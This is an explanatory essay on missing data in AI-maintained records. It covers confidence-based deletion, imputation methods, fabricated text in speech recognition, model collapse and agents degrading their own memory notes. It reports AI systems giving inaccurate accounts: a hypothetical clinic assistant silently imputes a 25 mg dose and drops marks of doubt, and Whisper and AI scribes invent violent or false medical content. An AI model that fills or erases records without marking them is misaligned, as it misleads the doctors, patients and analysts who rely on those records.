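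An analyst can sometimes show that data are not missing completely at random by finding that people with gaps in their data differ in other ways from people without them. But the remaining data aren't enough to tell whether the gaps also depend on the missing values themselves. The analyst has to know why the gaps arose. Survey researchers often have to guess, but an AI system that deletes an entry can record its reason.

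### Why a system's doubts follow a pattern

A system tends to doubt what it handles badly, and it handles some people's speech much worse than others'. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers, dating from 2021 to 2025, on eight sets of English recordings. The average gap in word error rate between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors in each set ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English.

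The gap shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose from one generation of systems to the next, by as much as 65 points. A clinic that updates its recogniser could therefore start losing a different group's notes.

If confidence scores predict errors at all, deleting doubtful entries will usually remove more from a group with more errors. There are exceptions, such as the blond men in Jones and colleagues' study, on whom the model made more errors without being less confident.

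The assistant may also doubt an entry because of its content, such as a 200 mg dose of sertraline when it seldom sees doses that high. If it deletes such entries, the doses are missing not at random, and a researcher who later uses the file to study high doses will find few or none.

### A thousand case notes

In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 case notes, 200 of them about patients who speak a rare language. Its assistant deletes every note that falls below a confidence threshold.

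| | Ordinary notes | Rare-language notes | Rare-language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Deleted | 20 | 120 | |
| Remaining | 780 | 80 | 9.3% |

The assistant has deleted 2.5% of the ordinary notes and 60% of the others. The remaining 860 notes don't show this imbalance. The assistant trusts all of them, so its average confidence in the notes on file has gone up. To find the gap, someone has to count the deletions by language or compare the file with another source, such as the appointment book.

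Now suppose that 10% of the ordinary patients and 30% of the rare-language patients had side effects, for a total of 140 patients, or 14%. If the assistant's deletions were unrelated to side effects within each group, the remaining notes include 78 ordinary patients and 24 rare-language patients with side effects. That is 102 out of 860, or 11.9%.

Tombstones that give the patient's language let an analyst correct this. The 80 remaining notes have to represent the original 200, so she counts each of them 2.5 times, and she counts each remaining ordinary note 800/780 times. This restores the total to 140 in 1,000. Statisticians call the method inverse probability weighting, because each weight is 1 divided by the chance that a note survived.

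A tombstone that records only "note removed 12 June" wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't show which group lost the note. Weighting can't restore lost detail either. With 80 notes instead of 200, the typical sampling error for the rare group's side-effect rate rises from about 3 percentage points to 5. If the assistant had deleted all 200, the group would have no notes to weight.

It also fails if the assistant's doubts depend on whether a note mentions side effects. Patients with side effects may describe unfamiliar symptoms and drugs, which are harder to transcribe. Suppose the assistant still deletes 120 rare-language notes, but these include 48 of the 60 that mention side effects. The tombstones look the same as before, so the analyst uses the same weights and gets the wrong answer.

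| What the analyst has | Estimate if deletions were unrelated to side effects | If notes with side effects were likelier to go |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining notes only | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Remaining notes and tombstones | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| All notes, with doubtful ones flagged and checked | 14.0% | 14.0% |

A flag preserves the doubtful note, so someone can compare it with the recording. If the clinic can't check all 140 doubtful notes, the assistant could keep a random tenth of them, and the clinic could check those and count each one ten times. The estimate would be rough, but it wouldn't depend on why the assistant doubted the notes.

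It would also help if the assistant deleted only the doubtful lines instead of the whole note. The file would then still include 200 rare-language patients and most of what they said. Columbia Public Health's *Missing Data and Multiple Imputation* calls the loss of whole observations perhaps the most troubling kind of missing data.

### Models that discard their own labels

Self-training in machine learning is a close counterpart. A model learns from a small number of examples labelled by people, labels many more itself, and then learns from its own labels. A wrong label can reinforce the mistake that produced it, so developers often discard labels to which the model assigns low confidence.

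*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) popularised a simple version of this. The model labels a slightly altered copy of a photograph, and the label counts only if the model gives it a probability of at least 95%. The model is then trained to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. With 250 hand-labelled photographs, it reached 94.9% accuracy on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Much lower thresholds reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of the labels mattered more than their number.

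FixMatch keeps photographs that fail the threshold, so the model can label them again later in training. But the clinic's assistant can't reassess a note it has deleted.

Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, measured what a 95% threshold discards. Their model learned seven types of sky from 1,000 labelled photographs, then labelled 9,000 others. It kept about 5,200 of its labels, of which 97.6% were right. But 71.9% of the discarded labels were also right, so the threshold discarded roughly 2,700 correct labels to remove 1,100 wrong ones.

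The losses were as uneven as in the case notes. The threshold kept 91% of the clear skies but only 16% of the mixed skies, the rarest and hardest type. Mixed skies fell from about 3.5% of the photographs to 1%. Training on the kept labels was no better than training for equally long on the 1,000 labelled photographs alone, because the kept labels, though accurate, were mostly for skies the model already recognised.

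Bou Dagher and colleagues also tried something closer to flagging, giving true labels to the photographs the model was least sure of. With the same total of 1,000 true labels, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the score for mixed skies rose from 0.39 to 0.50. That score combines how many of the mixed skies the model found with how often it was right when it labelled a sky as mixed.

### Keeping, weighting or relabelling

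Keeping doubtful labels uncorrected can be worse than discarding them. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the labels FixMatch rejects are not a random selection. In the model's internal representation, a typical rejected photograph was about as close to another category as to its own, while a typical accepted one was less than half as far from its own category as from another. They then trained a second network to choose promising rejects and correct their labels. The table gives the results for one of the five self-training methods they tested, on photographs in 100 categories.

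| What happened to the rejected labels | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Discarded | 39.6% |
| Promising ones reused unchanged | 44.5% |
| Random ones corrected and reused | 40.3% |
| Promising ones corrected and reused | 38.0% |

Results varied by several points between runs, so the last row alone is weak evidence. But correcting the promising labels lowered the average error in all 30 of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, by a mean of 1.5 points. Correction can also go wrong. For one tiny picture of a tulip, the second network moved the right answer from second place to fortieth, and the model ended up classifying it as a poppy.

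A developer can also use a different threshold for each category. The method in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) accepts labels more readily for categories that the model has learned poorly or predicts too rarely. In a task of labelling the parts of an image, either adjustment alone let the model find 76–77% of the rare categories, and both together raised this to 86%. The categories have to be known in advance, so this wouldn't help a clinic that hasn't recorded its patients' languages.

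Another option is to keep the probability instead of rounding it to a yes or no. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, worked out how much rounding distorts later comparisons between two groups. In the simplest case, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by

κ = share of real members among the "yes" labels − share among the "no" labels

Suppose a program guesses which patients speak a rare language. Of those it labels "yes", 95% speak it, but so do 15% of those it labels "no". The difference between these rates, κ, is 0.80, so a true 20-point difference in side effects between speakers and non-speakers looks like 16 points. Dropping the doubtful patients can bring κ closer to 1, but leaves fewer patients to compare. Using the program's probabilities instead of its labels avoids the distortion, as long as they are accurate for every kind of patient in the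 analysis. A clinic that flags doubtful entries therefore has a reason to store the probabilities too.

Weighting makes sense only for entries worth keeping. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes training speech recognisers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, recommends keeping and weighting recordings that are hard but valid, and correcting or excluding those with wrong transcripts. Filtering too much can erase dialects and rare terms. Both kinds of recording get low confidence scores, so the paper suggests that native speakers should judge the doubtful cases.

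### The case for deleting

False entries do harm while they remain in use, as the distorted notes did in Liu and Zhao's tests. Later processing can also multiply an error. *SemiScope* (2026), a paper on software that detects security problems, describes how developers create artificial examples of a rare category by imitating existing ones. If some of the existing examples are mislabeled, the artificial ones repeat the error.

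Deletion can even protect a small group. When *FineWeb2* (2025) collected web text for rare languages, sometimes more than 90% of the text was in a related, more common language. Removing pages without any of the rare language's typical words made the collections for some languages much purer. By contrast, common quality filters remove minority dialects and favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). FineWeb2 filtered on evidence specific to each rare language, while a general quality score penalises text for being unusual.

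Storage and attention are limited too. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), language models learned German better from repeated passes over a small, strictly filtered collection than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. However, in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that the advantage of filtering disappears with enough computing power. They compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computing power was scarce and the best when it was plentiful.

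A doctor with five minutes before an appointment is in some ways like the model with little computing power, and might do better with a short file she can trust, while a researcher with a month can use the doubtful notes. The clinic can serve both by keeping doubtful entries but hiding them from the everyday view.

Mohri and colleagues' result gives less support to keeping false entries. Most of the poor text in their experiments was recognisably poor, and they acknowledge that falsehoods that look exactly like good text could still do damage. A wrong dose in a tidy note is a falsehood of this kind, so any doubtful entry the clinic keeps needs a visible mark.

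Some information should not stay on file, such as a remark about a patient's neighbour that the scribe picked up by accident, and sometimes the law requires erasure. If the clinic leaves a tombstone, a marker showing that an entry was deleted, an analyst can still count the deletions. In a small town, even "note removed, rare-language speaker" might identify someone, but the clinic can keep monthly totals by language instead. Those totals would still show that the assistant deleted 60% of one group's notes and 2.5% of everyone else's.

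## When is it legitimate to fill a gap with an inferred value?

Gaps in a record can mislead anyone who counts its entries, so filling them with good guesses can make the counts more accurate. Official statisticians do this routinely. But a guess that improves a count may still not belong in an individual patient's file.

### One guess or several

In a hypothetical example, a clinic wants to know how many of its patients had side effects, but the entry is missing for 100 of them. Similar patients have side effects 20% of the time.

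If the assistant fills all 100 gaps with the likeliest value, "no side effects", about 80 entries will be right, but the clinic's count of patients with side effects will be about 20 too low. If it instead draws each value at random, with a 20% chance of "side effects", the count will be about right. But only about 68 entries will be right, and about 16 of the 20 "side effects" entries will be for patients who had none. The random draw is therefore better for a researcher who needs the count, but worse for a doctor who relies on individual entries.

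Filling each gap once, by either method, is called single imputation. It makes results look more certain than they are, because the analysis software treats the filled-in values as observed. Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s and 1980s, fills the gaps several times with fresh random draws, producing several complete copies of the file. The researcher can then see how much the results differ between copies.

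Rubin's rule combines the results. If Ū is the average variance that the copies report, B is the variance between their estimates, and m is the number of copies, the total variance is

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B

Suppose five copies give side-effect rates of 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%, and the variances of these estimates average 4, about what 245 patients would give. The combined estimate is the mean, 11%. The squared differences from the mean add up to 10, and dividing by m − 1 = 4 gives B = 2.5. The total variance is 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7, so the standard error is √7, or 2.65 percentage points.

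A researcher with only the middle copy would report a standard error of 2 and a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. With all five copies, and the usual correction for having so few, the interval is about 5.5% to 16.5%. More copies wouldn't narrow it much. With 20 copies and the same B, the standard error would still be 2.57, because most of the added uncertainty comes from the missing answers.

Multiple imputation lets totals reflect the uncertainty caused by missing values, but it doesn't make any single entry true. If five imputed copies of a dataset give one patient doses of 25, 50, 50, 100 and 50 mg, the doctor learns that the dose is uncertain, which she could have learned faster from a flag. If someone copies one of those doses into the patient's file, that entry is a single imputation again.

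Like reweighting, the method fails if notes that mention side effects are more likely to be missing and nothing else on file accounts for the difference. All five copies will then be too low. They may still agree closely, so a small B is not evidence that the imputed values are right.

### Correcting AI labels with a small sample

When a language model reads 10,000 notes and labels the ones that mention side effects, its labels are imputed values too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use such labels without having to trust them. People label a small random sample by hand, and the researcher measures how far the model's labels are off on that sample and corrects the overall figure by the same amount:

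estimate = average AI label in the large set − average error of the AI labels in the checked sample

For example, a model might label 14% of 10,000 notes as mentioning side effects. Staff check another 400 randomly chosen notes. The model had labelled 52 of these (13%) as mentioning side effects, but staff find 68 (17%), because the model missed 20 and wrongly labelled 4. The model's figure is 4 percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 notes is 14 + 4 = 18%.

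| What the researcher uses | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels | 14% | 13.3% to 14.7% |
| 400 checked notes | 17% | 13.3% to 20.7% |
| Both | 18% | 15.5% to 20.5% |

The AI labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the errors the staff found. Combining the AI labels with the checked notes gives an interval about a third narrower than using the checked notes alone.

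Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on data where they knew the true answers. In every application, treating the predictions as real measurements produced an interval that missed the truth. Researchers needed 189 human-labelled images with the method, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 21 labelled plots of land instead of 35 to detect deforestation in the Amazon. The reduction was proportionally smaller in a study of health insurance, from 6,653 labelled cases to 5,569.

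If the model's labels are poor, the correction can add more noise than the labels remove, making the confidence interval wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get. When they are useless, their weight drops towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

The checked sample has to resemble the rest of the file, so the clinic can't use only the notes its doctors opened because of a flag.

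The correction applies only to the total. At the error rates in the example, about 500 of the 10,000 notes would still have a label that misses a side effect, and about 100 would have a label that wrongly indicates one.

### Inferring people's race

Some values are missing because the law discourages asking for them. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that US law restricts most lenders from asking applicants about their race, with exceptions such as home mortgages. The same law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, which is hard to check without knowing each applicant's race. Official guidelines therefore ask examiners to consider estimating it indirectly.

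The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, used multiple imputation to add race and ethnicity to a random 2% sample of American adults with credit records in 2013. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) describes three checkpoints that the researchers recommend: auditing the source data for bias before imputing, looking for bias that each step could introduce during the work, and asking afterwards whether the results are accurate enough for the intended use.

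At each checkpoint, if the researchers can't reduce a risk to an acceptable level, they should abandon the imputation or leave its results unused.

One lesson the Urban Institute drew was to examine outcomes separately by race and ethnicity. If an imputation is right for 95% of a group that makes up four fifths of the population and for 70% of everyone else, it is right for 90% overall, but wrong six times as often for the smaller group. Another lesson was that imputed values must be fit for a particular purpose. Values good enough to compare home ownership between groups may be useless for describing an individual borrower, and a lender who used them to decide on a loan would be doing what the law is meant to prevent.

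Consent is a harder problem. When a researcher infers a person's race, that person never stated it and might have declined to. Asking millions of people is seldom practical, so the researchers recommend involving the affected communities from the start and setting up advisory boards with real power over the imputation. A board can stop a harmful project, but it can't consent for each person in the file. The lack of individual consent seems easier to accept when the values appear only in totals. If a scribe guesses a patient's ethnicity from her surname and writes it in her notes, the guess will be in her record at every later appointment, so she has a much stronger claim to be asked.

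Leaving the gap can also do harm. Missing data on race have obscured disparities in health, wealth and the justice system, according to the Urban Institute (2021). *Implications of missingness in self-reported data for estimating racial and ethnic disparities* (Yee, Hoopes and colleagues, 2022) studied Oregon's Medicaid program, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes. It compared 22 measures of care, using either the race that people had reported or an estimate based on their surname and address.

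In medical records, where only 4.9% of people had no race on file, dropping those people and estimating their race gave statistically similar gaps between groups. In insurance claims, where 42.5% had none, the two methods gave substantially different results for almost half the measures, and the gaps between Black and white patients were generally larger with the estimates. The claims data can't show which results are right, but the close agreement in the more complete records suggests that dropping people had made inequality look smaller than it was.

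### A seat in Congress

In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled on whether a census may use inferred values to fill gaps in its count. In the 2000 census, the Census Bureau sent forms to a national list of addresses and visited several times where it got no usable reply. For some addresses, it then still didn't know how many people lived there, or whether the building was a home at all. It filled each of these gaps by copying the answer from the nearest neighbour of the same type, such as another flat, that had also failed to return its form by post. A household that needed a visit is presumably a better guide to other such households than one that replied by post.

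This method, hot-deck imputation, added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the population. It raised North Carolina's count by 0.4% but Utah's by only 0.2%, and the difference moved one seat in the House of Representatives from Utah to North Carolina.

Utah sued, arguing that the method was a form of sampling, which the law forbids for dividing up seats, and that the Constitution's demand for an "actual Enumeration" rules out inference. The Court upheld the census, though four of the nine justices disagreed at least in part. Dwyer's *Utah v. Evans*, a law review article named after the case, calls the method "sampling in disguise". The Brennan Center (2002), a legal institute, defended the method as a guard against bias and said that administrations of both parties had used it since 1960.

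The alternative was to count nobody at the unresolved addresses. But zero is also an inferred value, and usually a worse one for a building that probably had people in it. Similarly, a researcher who counts the patients with side effects recorded in the clinic's file implicitly treats every blank entry as "none".

The Supreme Court majority said this use of imputation was within the limits because the Bureau had made every effort to reach each household, the inference affected a tiny share of the population, and the alternative was far less accurate. It thought manipulation highly unlikely under those conditions, but it didn't approve imputation in general.

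The clinic's assistant, which replaced an unclear "sertraline 50 mg" with 25 mg from an old prescription, would fail the first of these conditions because it could have asked the doctor. It would also fail the second in a sense, because the patient's whole dose depends on that one imputed value.

### The month without prices

The US consumer price index for October 2025 relied on carrying old values forward, the method the assistant used. A government shutdown stopped most price collection from 1 October to 12 November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the bureau normally estimates a missing price from similar items whose prices it collected that month. It had no such prices for October, so its system used the last known price. For most goods and services, that was September's. For rents, it was April's, because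 the bureau surveys each group of homes only every six months.

The bureau knew that its method would understate inflation if prices were rising. It kept the method because the method was already documented and tested, and because inventing a new one at the last minute could have looked like manipulation. A change of that size would also have required a public comment period.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish the carried-forward prices as October's figures. Its tables show a dash, with a footnote attributing the gap to the lapse in funding, and its online inflation calculator won't calculate anything from that month, according to the bureau's *BLS handling of missing data*. This goes further than the rule of marking every imputed value, since most readers never see the value.

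Leaving the published gap open let people fill it differently for different purposes. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025), for instance, describes how the bank used its own forecasting model to fill it.

| Use | Treatment of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Published tables | A dash and a footnote |
| Calculating November's index | Last known prices carried forward |
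| Average for 2025 | Mean of the other 11 months |
| Seasonal adjustment | Geometric mean of September and November |
| Cleveland Fed's forecasts | Its own model's estimate |

If the bureau had entered September's prices in October's column without flagging them, a forecaster would have concluded that prices had not changed that month.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later checked how much the choice had mattered. In *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (2026), it recalculated housing costs with several other methods, such as assuming that October's rents rose as fast as November's, or that they followed the trend since 2021.

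| | Published 12-month rent increase | With the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.40% | 3.40% |
| November 2025 | 2.96% | 3.21% to 3.50% |
| March 2026 | 2.56% | 2.81% to 3.11% |
| April 2026 | 2.79% | 2.79% to 2.81% |

Nobody knows October's actual rents, so the other methods are guesses too, but they all put rent inflation higher for six months. The gap closed in April, when surveyors returned to the same homes and the bureau could compare the new rents with the last ones it had collected. April's monthly increase was unusually high, at about 0.5%, because it included the increases that October's figure had left out.

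Fresh observations arrived on a known date and corrected the error. There is no known date on which new information will correct a patient's old dose, so if the assistant carries 25 mg forward at every visit where the recording is unclear, the entry could stay wrong for years.

The dash marked only October, but the rent figures from November to March also depended on the imputed values, and someone looking only at March would have had to read the bureau's explanation to know that. Similarly, in the clinic, if the assistant marks the dose as inferred and then writes "stable on 25 mg since March" in a summary, it has to mark the dose as inferred there too.

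The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lost two months of its household spending survey to the shutdown. For that gap, it considered not only imputation but also modelling the spending of whole groups and giving more weight to the households it did interview, much as an analyst can reweight a file of notes after deletions.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition software also fills gaps, but it has no rule for when to do so and doesn't mark what it has filled in. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on 13,140 short interview recordings. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

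The researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice, a few days or weeks apart, and looked at transcripts that differed between the runs and were longer than what the person had said. Invented text tended to change between runs. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and about an egg wash the second.

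They confirmed inventions in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times. About 38% of the transcripts with inventions contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or false medical details. After one speaker's remark about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a knife and several killings. ABC News reports that it invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics" in another recording.

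Many of the invented passages seem to come from pauses. A modern speech recogniser predicts likely words as well as matching sounds, and when nobody is speaking it has little sound to match. On average, 41% of a recording of a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the rest. A larger share of silence predicted invented text even after the researchers accounted for diagnosis and other speaker characteristics. The same could happen when a patient hesitates before answering a difficult question.

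Speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no fabricated text comparable to Whisper's on the same 187 recordings. The comparison is biased in their favour, because Koenecke and colleagues had picked those recordings for Whisper's failures on them. It still shows that a recogniser can transcribe speech with such pauses without filling them.

Statisticians who impute data for a household know which household's data they filled in. The invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts, however, look exactly like the real ones, so readers can identify them only by checking the recording. Nabla, whose medical scribe used Whisper, erased its recordings. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

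### What has changed since

Whisper improved during the study. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through it again in December 2023, it invented text for only 12 of them, though 9 of those were of people with aphasia.

In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Nabla (2024) wrote that it had spent three years and $5 million addressing Whisper's known limitations. Two days later, in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Nabla (2024) reported tests on the recordings from the study and called its own model immune to the problems found there. But Nabla's *Trust Center* states that the company still stores no audio by default and keeps clinical notes for 14 days unless the client chooses otherwise. A test on 187 old interviews may well show that the software has improved, but not whether a particular patient's note is right.

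Recordings that contain no speech remain a problem, and the researchers who study them have found very different rates:

- *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. Much of it was filler, repeated acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same version on their own recordings. They found that Whisper's internal activity already showed when it was about to invent something, and by adjusting that activity they cut the rate to 27.3%, with slightly more errors on real speech.
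- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested four newer systems from other developers. They wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise. A model trained to recognise when the signal was too uncertain did so for 4.5%.

The rates aren't comparable, because they depend on the type and length of the recordings. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI, but the last of these tests suggests that it no longer is. It also suggests that developers can train a system to leave a gap.

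AI scribes have spread through health services faster than the means to check them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on findings by Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog. The English health service was using 27 such products, and regulators treated none of them as a medical device. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found this false claim in a letter after agreeing to let AI transcribe her visit.

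NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check what a scribe has written before they add it to the record. How well that works depends on the error. Most doctors would notice a mistaken mention of psychedelic mushrooms if they read the letter. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts a subtler case from Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes. In a test consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace, but one product's note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. The note was plausible and the clinician had mentioned the splint, so a doctor with no recording to check might sign it at the end of a long day.

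### When generated data replace the originals

Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so an invented value can affect later models even after the original record is deleted. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that a defect in Whisper "is not contained to Whisper". Two widely used related models, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, were trained on transcripts that Whisper generated.

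If developers repeat this over many generations and discard the original data each time, they can cause model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output grows more uniform and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Chance alone can remove rare items from a record when a model's output replaces it. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, three of which mention a rare drug. A model learns exactly how often each drug occurs, then writes 1,000 new notes, which replace the old ones and train the next model. The chance that none of the new notes mentions the drug is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. If that happens, no later model can bring the drug back, because the drug is missing from the training data. The chance that the drug has vanished is about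 39% after five rounds and about 60% after ten. A real model would also make mistakes, and one biased towards the most likely wording would lose rare drugs faster.

If the clinic keeps the original 1,000 notes and adds the new ones, the drug can't vanish, because the three real mentions are always in the training data. Shumailov and colleagues tested a milder version with a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

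In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference for a simple statistical model, a linear regression. If each round's generated data replace the last, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so that after ten rounds it is ten times as large as after one. If the data accumulate, the second round adds only a quarter of the first round's error, the third a ninth, and so on:

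1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore stays below twice its original size, however long the process continues. Each new batch has less effect because it is added to a growing dataset that still contains the real data.

Neither result means that generated data are always harmful. Developers get good results from training on generated solutions to mathematical problems when a program can check the answers first. Keeping the original data doesn't correct errors they already contained. Replacing all the real data in every round is an extreme case, though an agent that keeps rewriting its own notes and discarding the old ones comes close.

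To keep original entries in the training data, a developer has to know which entries are original. If the clinic uses its old notes to train the next scribe, the developer can leave out "sertraline 25 mg [inferred from March prescription]". Without the label, that inferred dose would be included with the doses that doctors said.

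## What happens when agents repeatedly rewrite their own memory?

Model collapse takes several generations of training. An agent with a long-term memory can go through a similar loop in a week, because it may replace its notes every night with new ones based on them.

The loop usually has four steps:

1. The agent stores a raw log of a piece of work, such as a consultation or a programming task. Researchers call this log an episode.
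2. It writes a note of whatever seems useful for later.
3. From time to time it consolidates its notes into fewer, more general ones, sometimes rereading the logs as well.
4. It reads the new notes before its next task, which produces the next log.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has three notes about one patient:

- March: "Sertraline 25 mg. Drowsy when she takes it in the morning."
- June: "Sertraline 50 mg [dose unclear at 03:12]."
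- August: "Might stop sertraline if she is still sleeping well in October."

It consolidates them into "Takes sertraline 50 mg in the evening and plans to stop in October." This sentence deletes the old dose, the drowsiness and the mark of doubt, and changes "might stop if" to "plans to stop". It also contains an unmarked imputation, because nobody said she takes the drug in the evening.

The assistant did these things without deciding to, because writing a plausible summary means leaving some things out and connecting the rest. If the next round starts from this summary alone, it can't restore what was left out. In Liu and Zhao's audit, the certainty recorded for most events had changed by the fourth round.

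### Nineteen solved puzzles

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang, Yanshan Lin and colleagues measured the damage with puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to a new grid. In one type, the change affects only the shapes inside a hollow frame.

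GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then gave it the same puzzles with the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 using its notes. When it instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it solved at least 18.

Bad evidence can't explain the drop, because every solution was correct. Luck probably explains some of it. A model sometimes solves a puzzle that it would usually fail, so if puzzles are chosen because the model solved them all, its score will tend to be lower the next time, with or without notes. In ten repeats, updating the notes after each puzzle gave an average of 55.8%, and updating them from all the puzzles at once gave 70.0%, a much smaller gap than in the single run.

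A wider set of 33 puzzles allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 solved these 58.5% of the time without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The loss of 20 points is smaller than the fall from 100%, but it is still large given that the model wrote its notes from correct answers to the same puzzles.

More experience also made notes worse in a simulated online shop. The agent scored 0.64 with notes drawn from 8 examples but only 0.20 with notes drawn from 128, the same as with no notes. In a simulated household, GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of notes, and a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then took over updating them using the same episodes. The notes became less useful to all three models the researchers tested. A clinic that gives the nightly updates to a cheap model could make good notes worse in the same way.

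### Which part of an update does the damage?

Dylan Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's memory can get worse. The model can lose information when it first turns an episode into a note, its existing notes can skew how it writes the new one, and repeated editing can gradually degrade the old notes.

To separate these causes, researchers gave 400 puzzles with solutions to GPT-5.4, one at a time, and restricted how it could view or edit its notes. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types.

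| How the model kept its memory | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrote notes in place | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw episodes and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

The difference between rewriting notes and only adding them could be chance, since the score for rewriting varied by about 7 points from run to run. Allowing deletion made a bigger difference, as a model that could delete bad notes but not repair them scored about 21 points higher than one that rewrote its notes. A badly repaired note stays in use and looks like any other, so it can mislead in a way that a deleted note can't.

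Hiding the old notes gave the best result of any method that wrote notes, but it isn't practical, because a model that can't see its notes can't avoid duplicates. In a version with eight puzzles per update, the model accumulated nearly five times as many entries and eventually ran out of room, and its accuracy didn't improve. Hiding the old notes seems to help mainly when updates are so frequent that early mistakes influence hundreds of later notes.

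Accuracy was lower with even the best notes than with the raw episodes, but part of the gap may be due to format, because the raw episodes contained the solutions as program code. When the researchers supplied the episodes in plain language instead, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with the best notes.

Some notes merged types of puzzle that need different solutions. Others had lost the condition under which a lesson applies, so the agent misapplied lessons between similar household chores, such as moving an object with and without washing it first. When the model saw only one type of puzzle for a long time, its notes fitted those examples too closely, and it failed on simple variations of puzzles it could still solve. In the online shop, one faulty note led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and removing that note raised the success rate.

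### What agents keep when they can choose

The researchers also gave agents two stores, one for raw episodes and one for general lessons. At each step, they could retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate episodes into a lesson. A second group of agents had to consolidate at every step and couldn't carry any episodes over to the next one.

The agents that could choose whether to retain, delete or consolidate quickly filled the first store to its limit and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, they generally solved more puzzles than the agents that had to consolidate. Nearly all the benefit came from the episodes. When the agents could read only the lessons, they did no better than with no memory. Agents that could retain and delete but never consolidate did at least as well as those with all three options.

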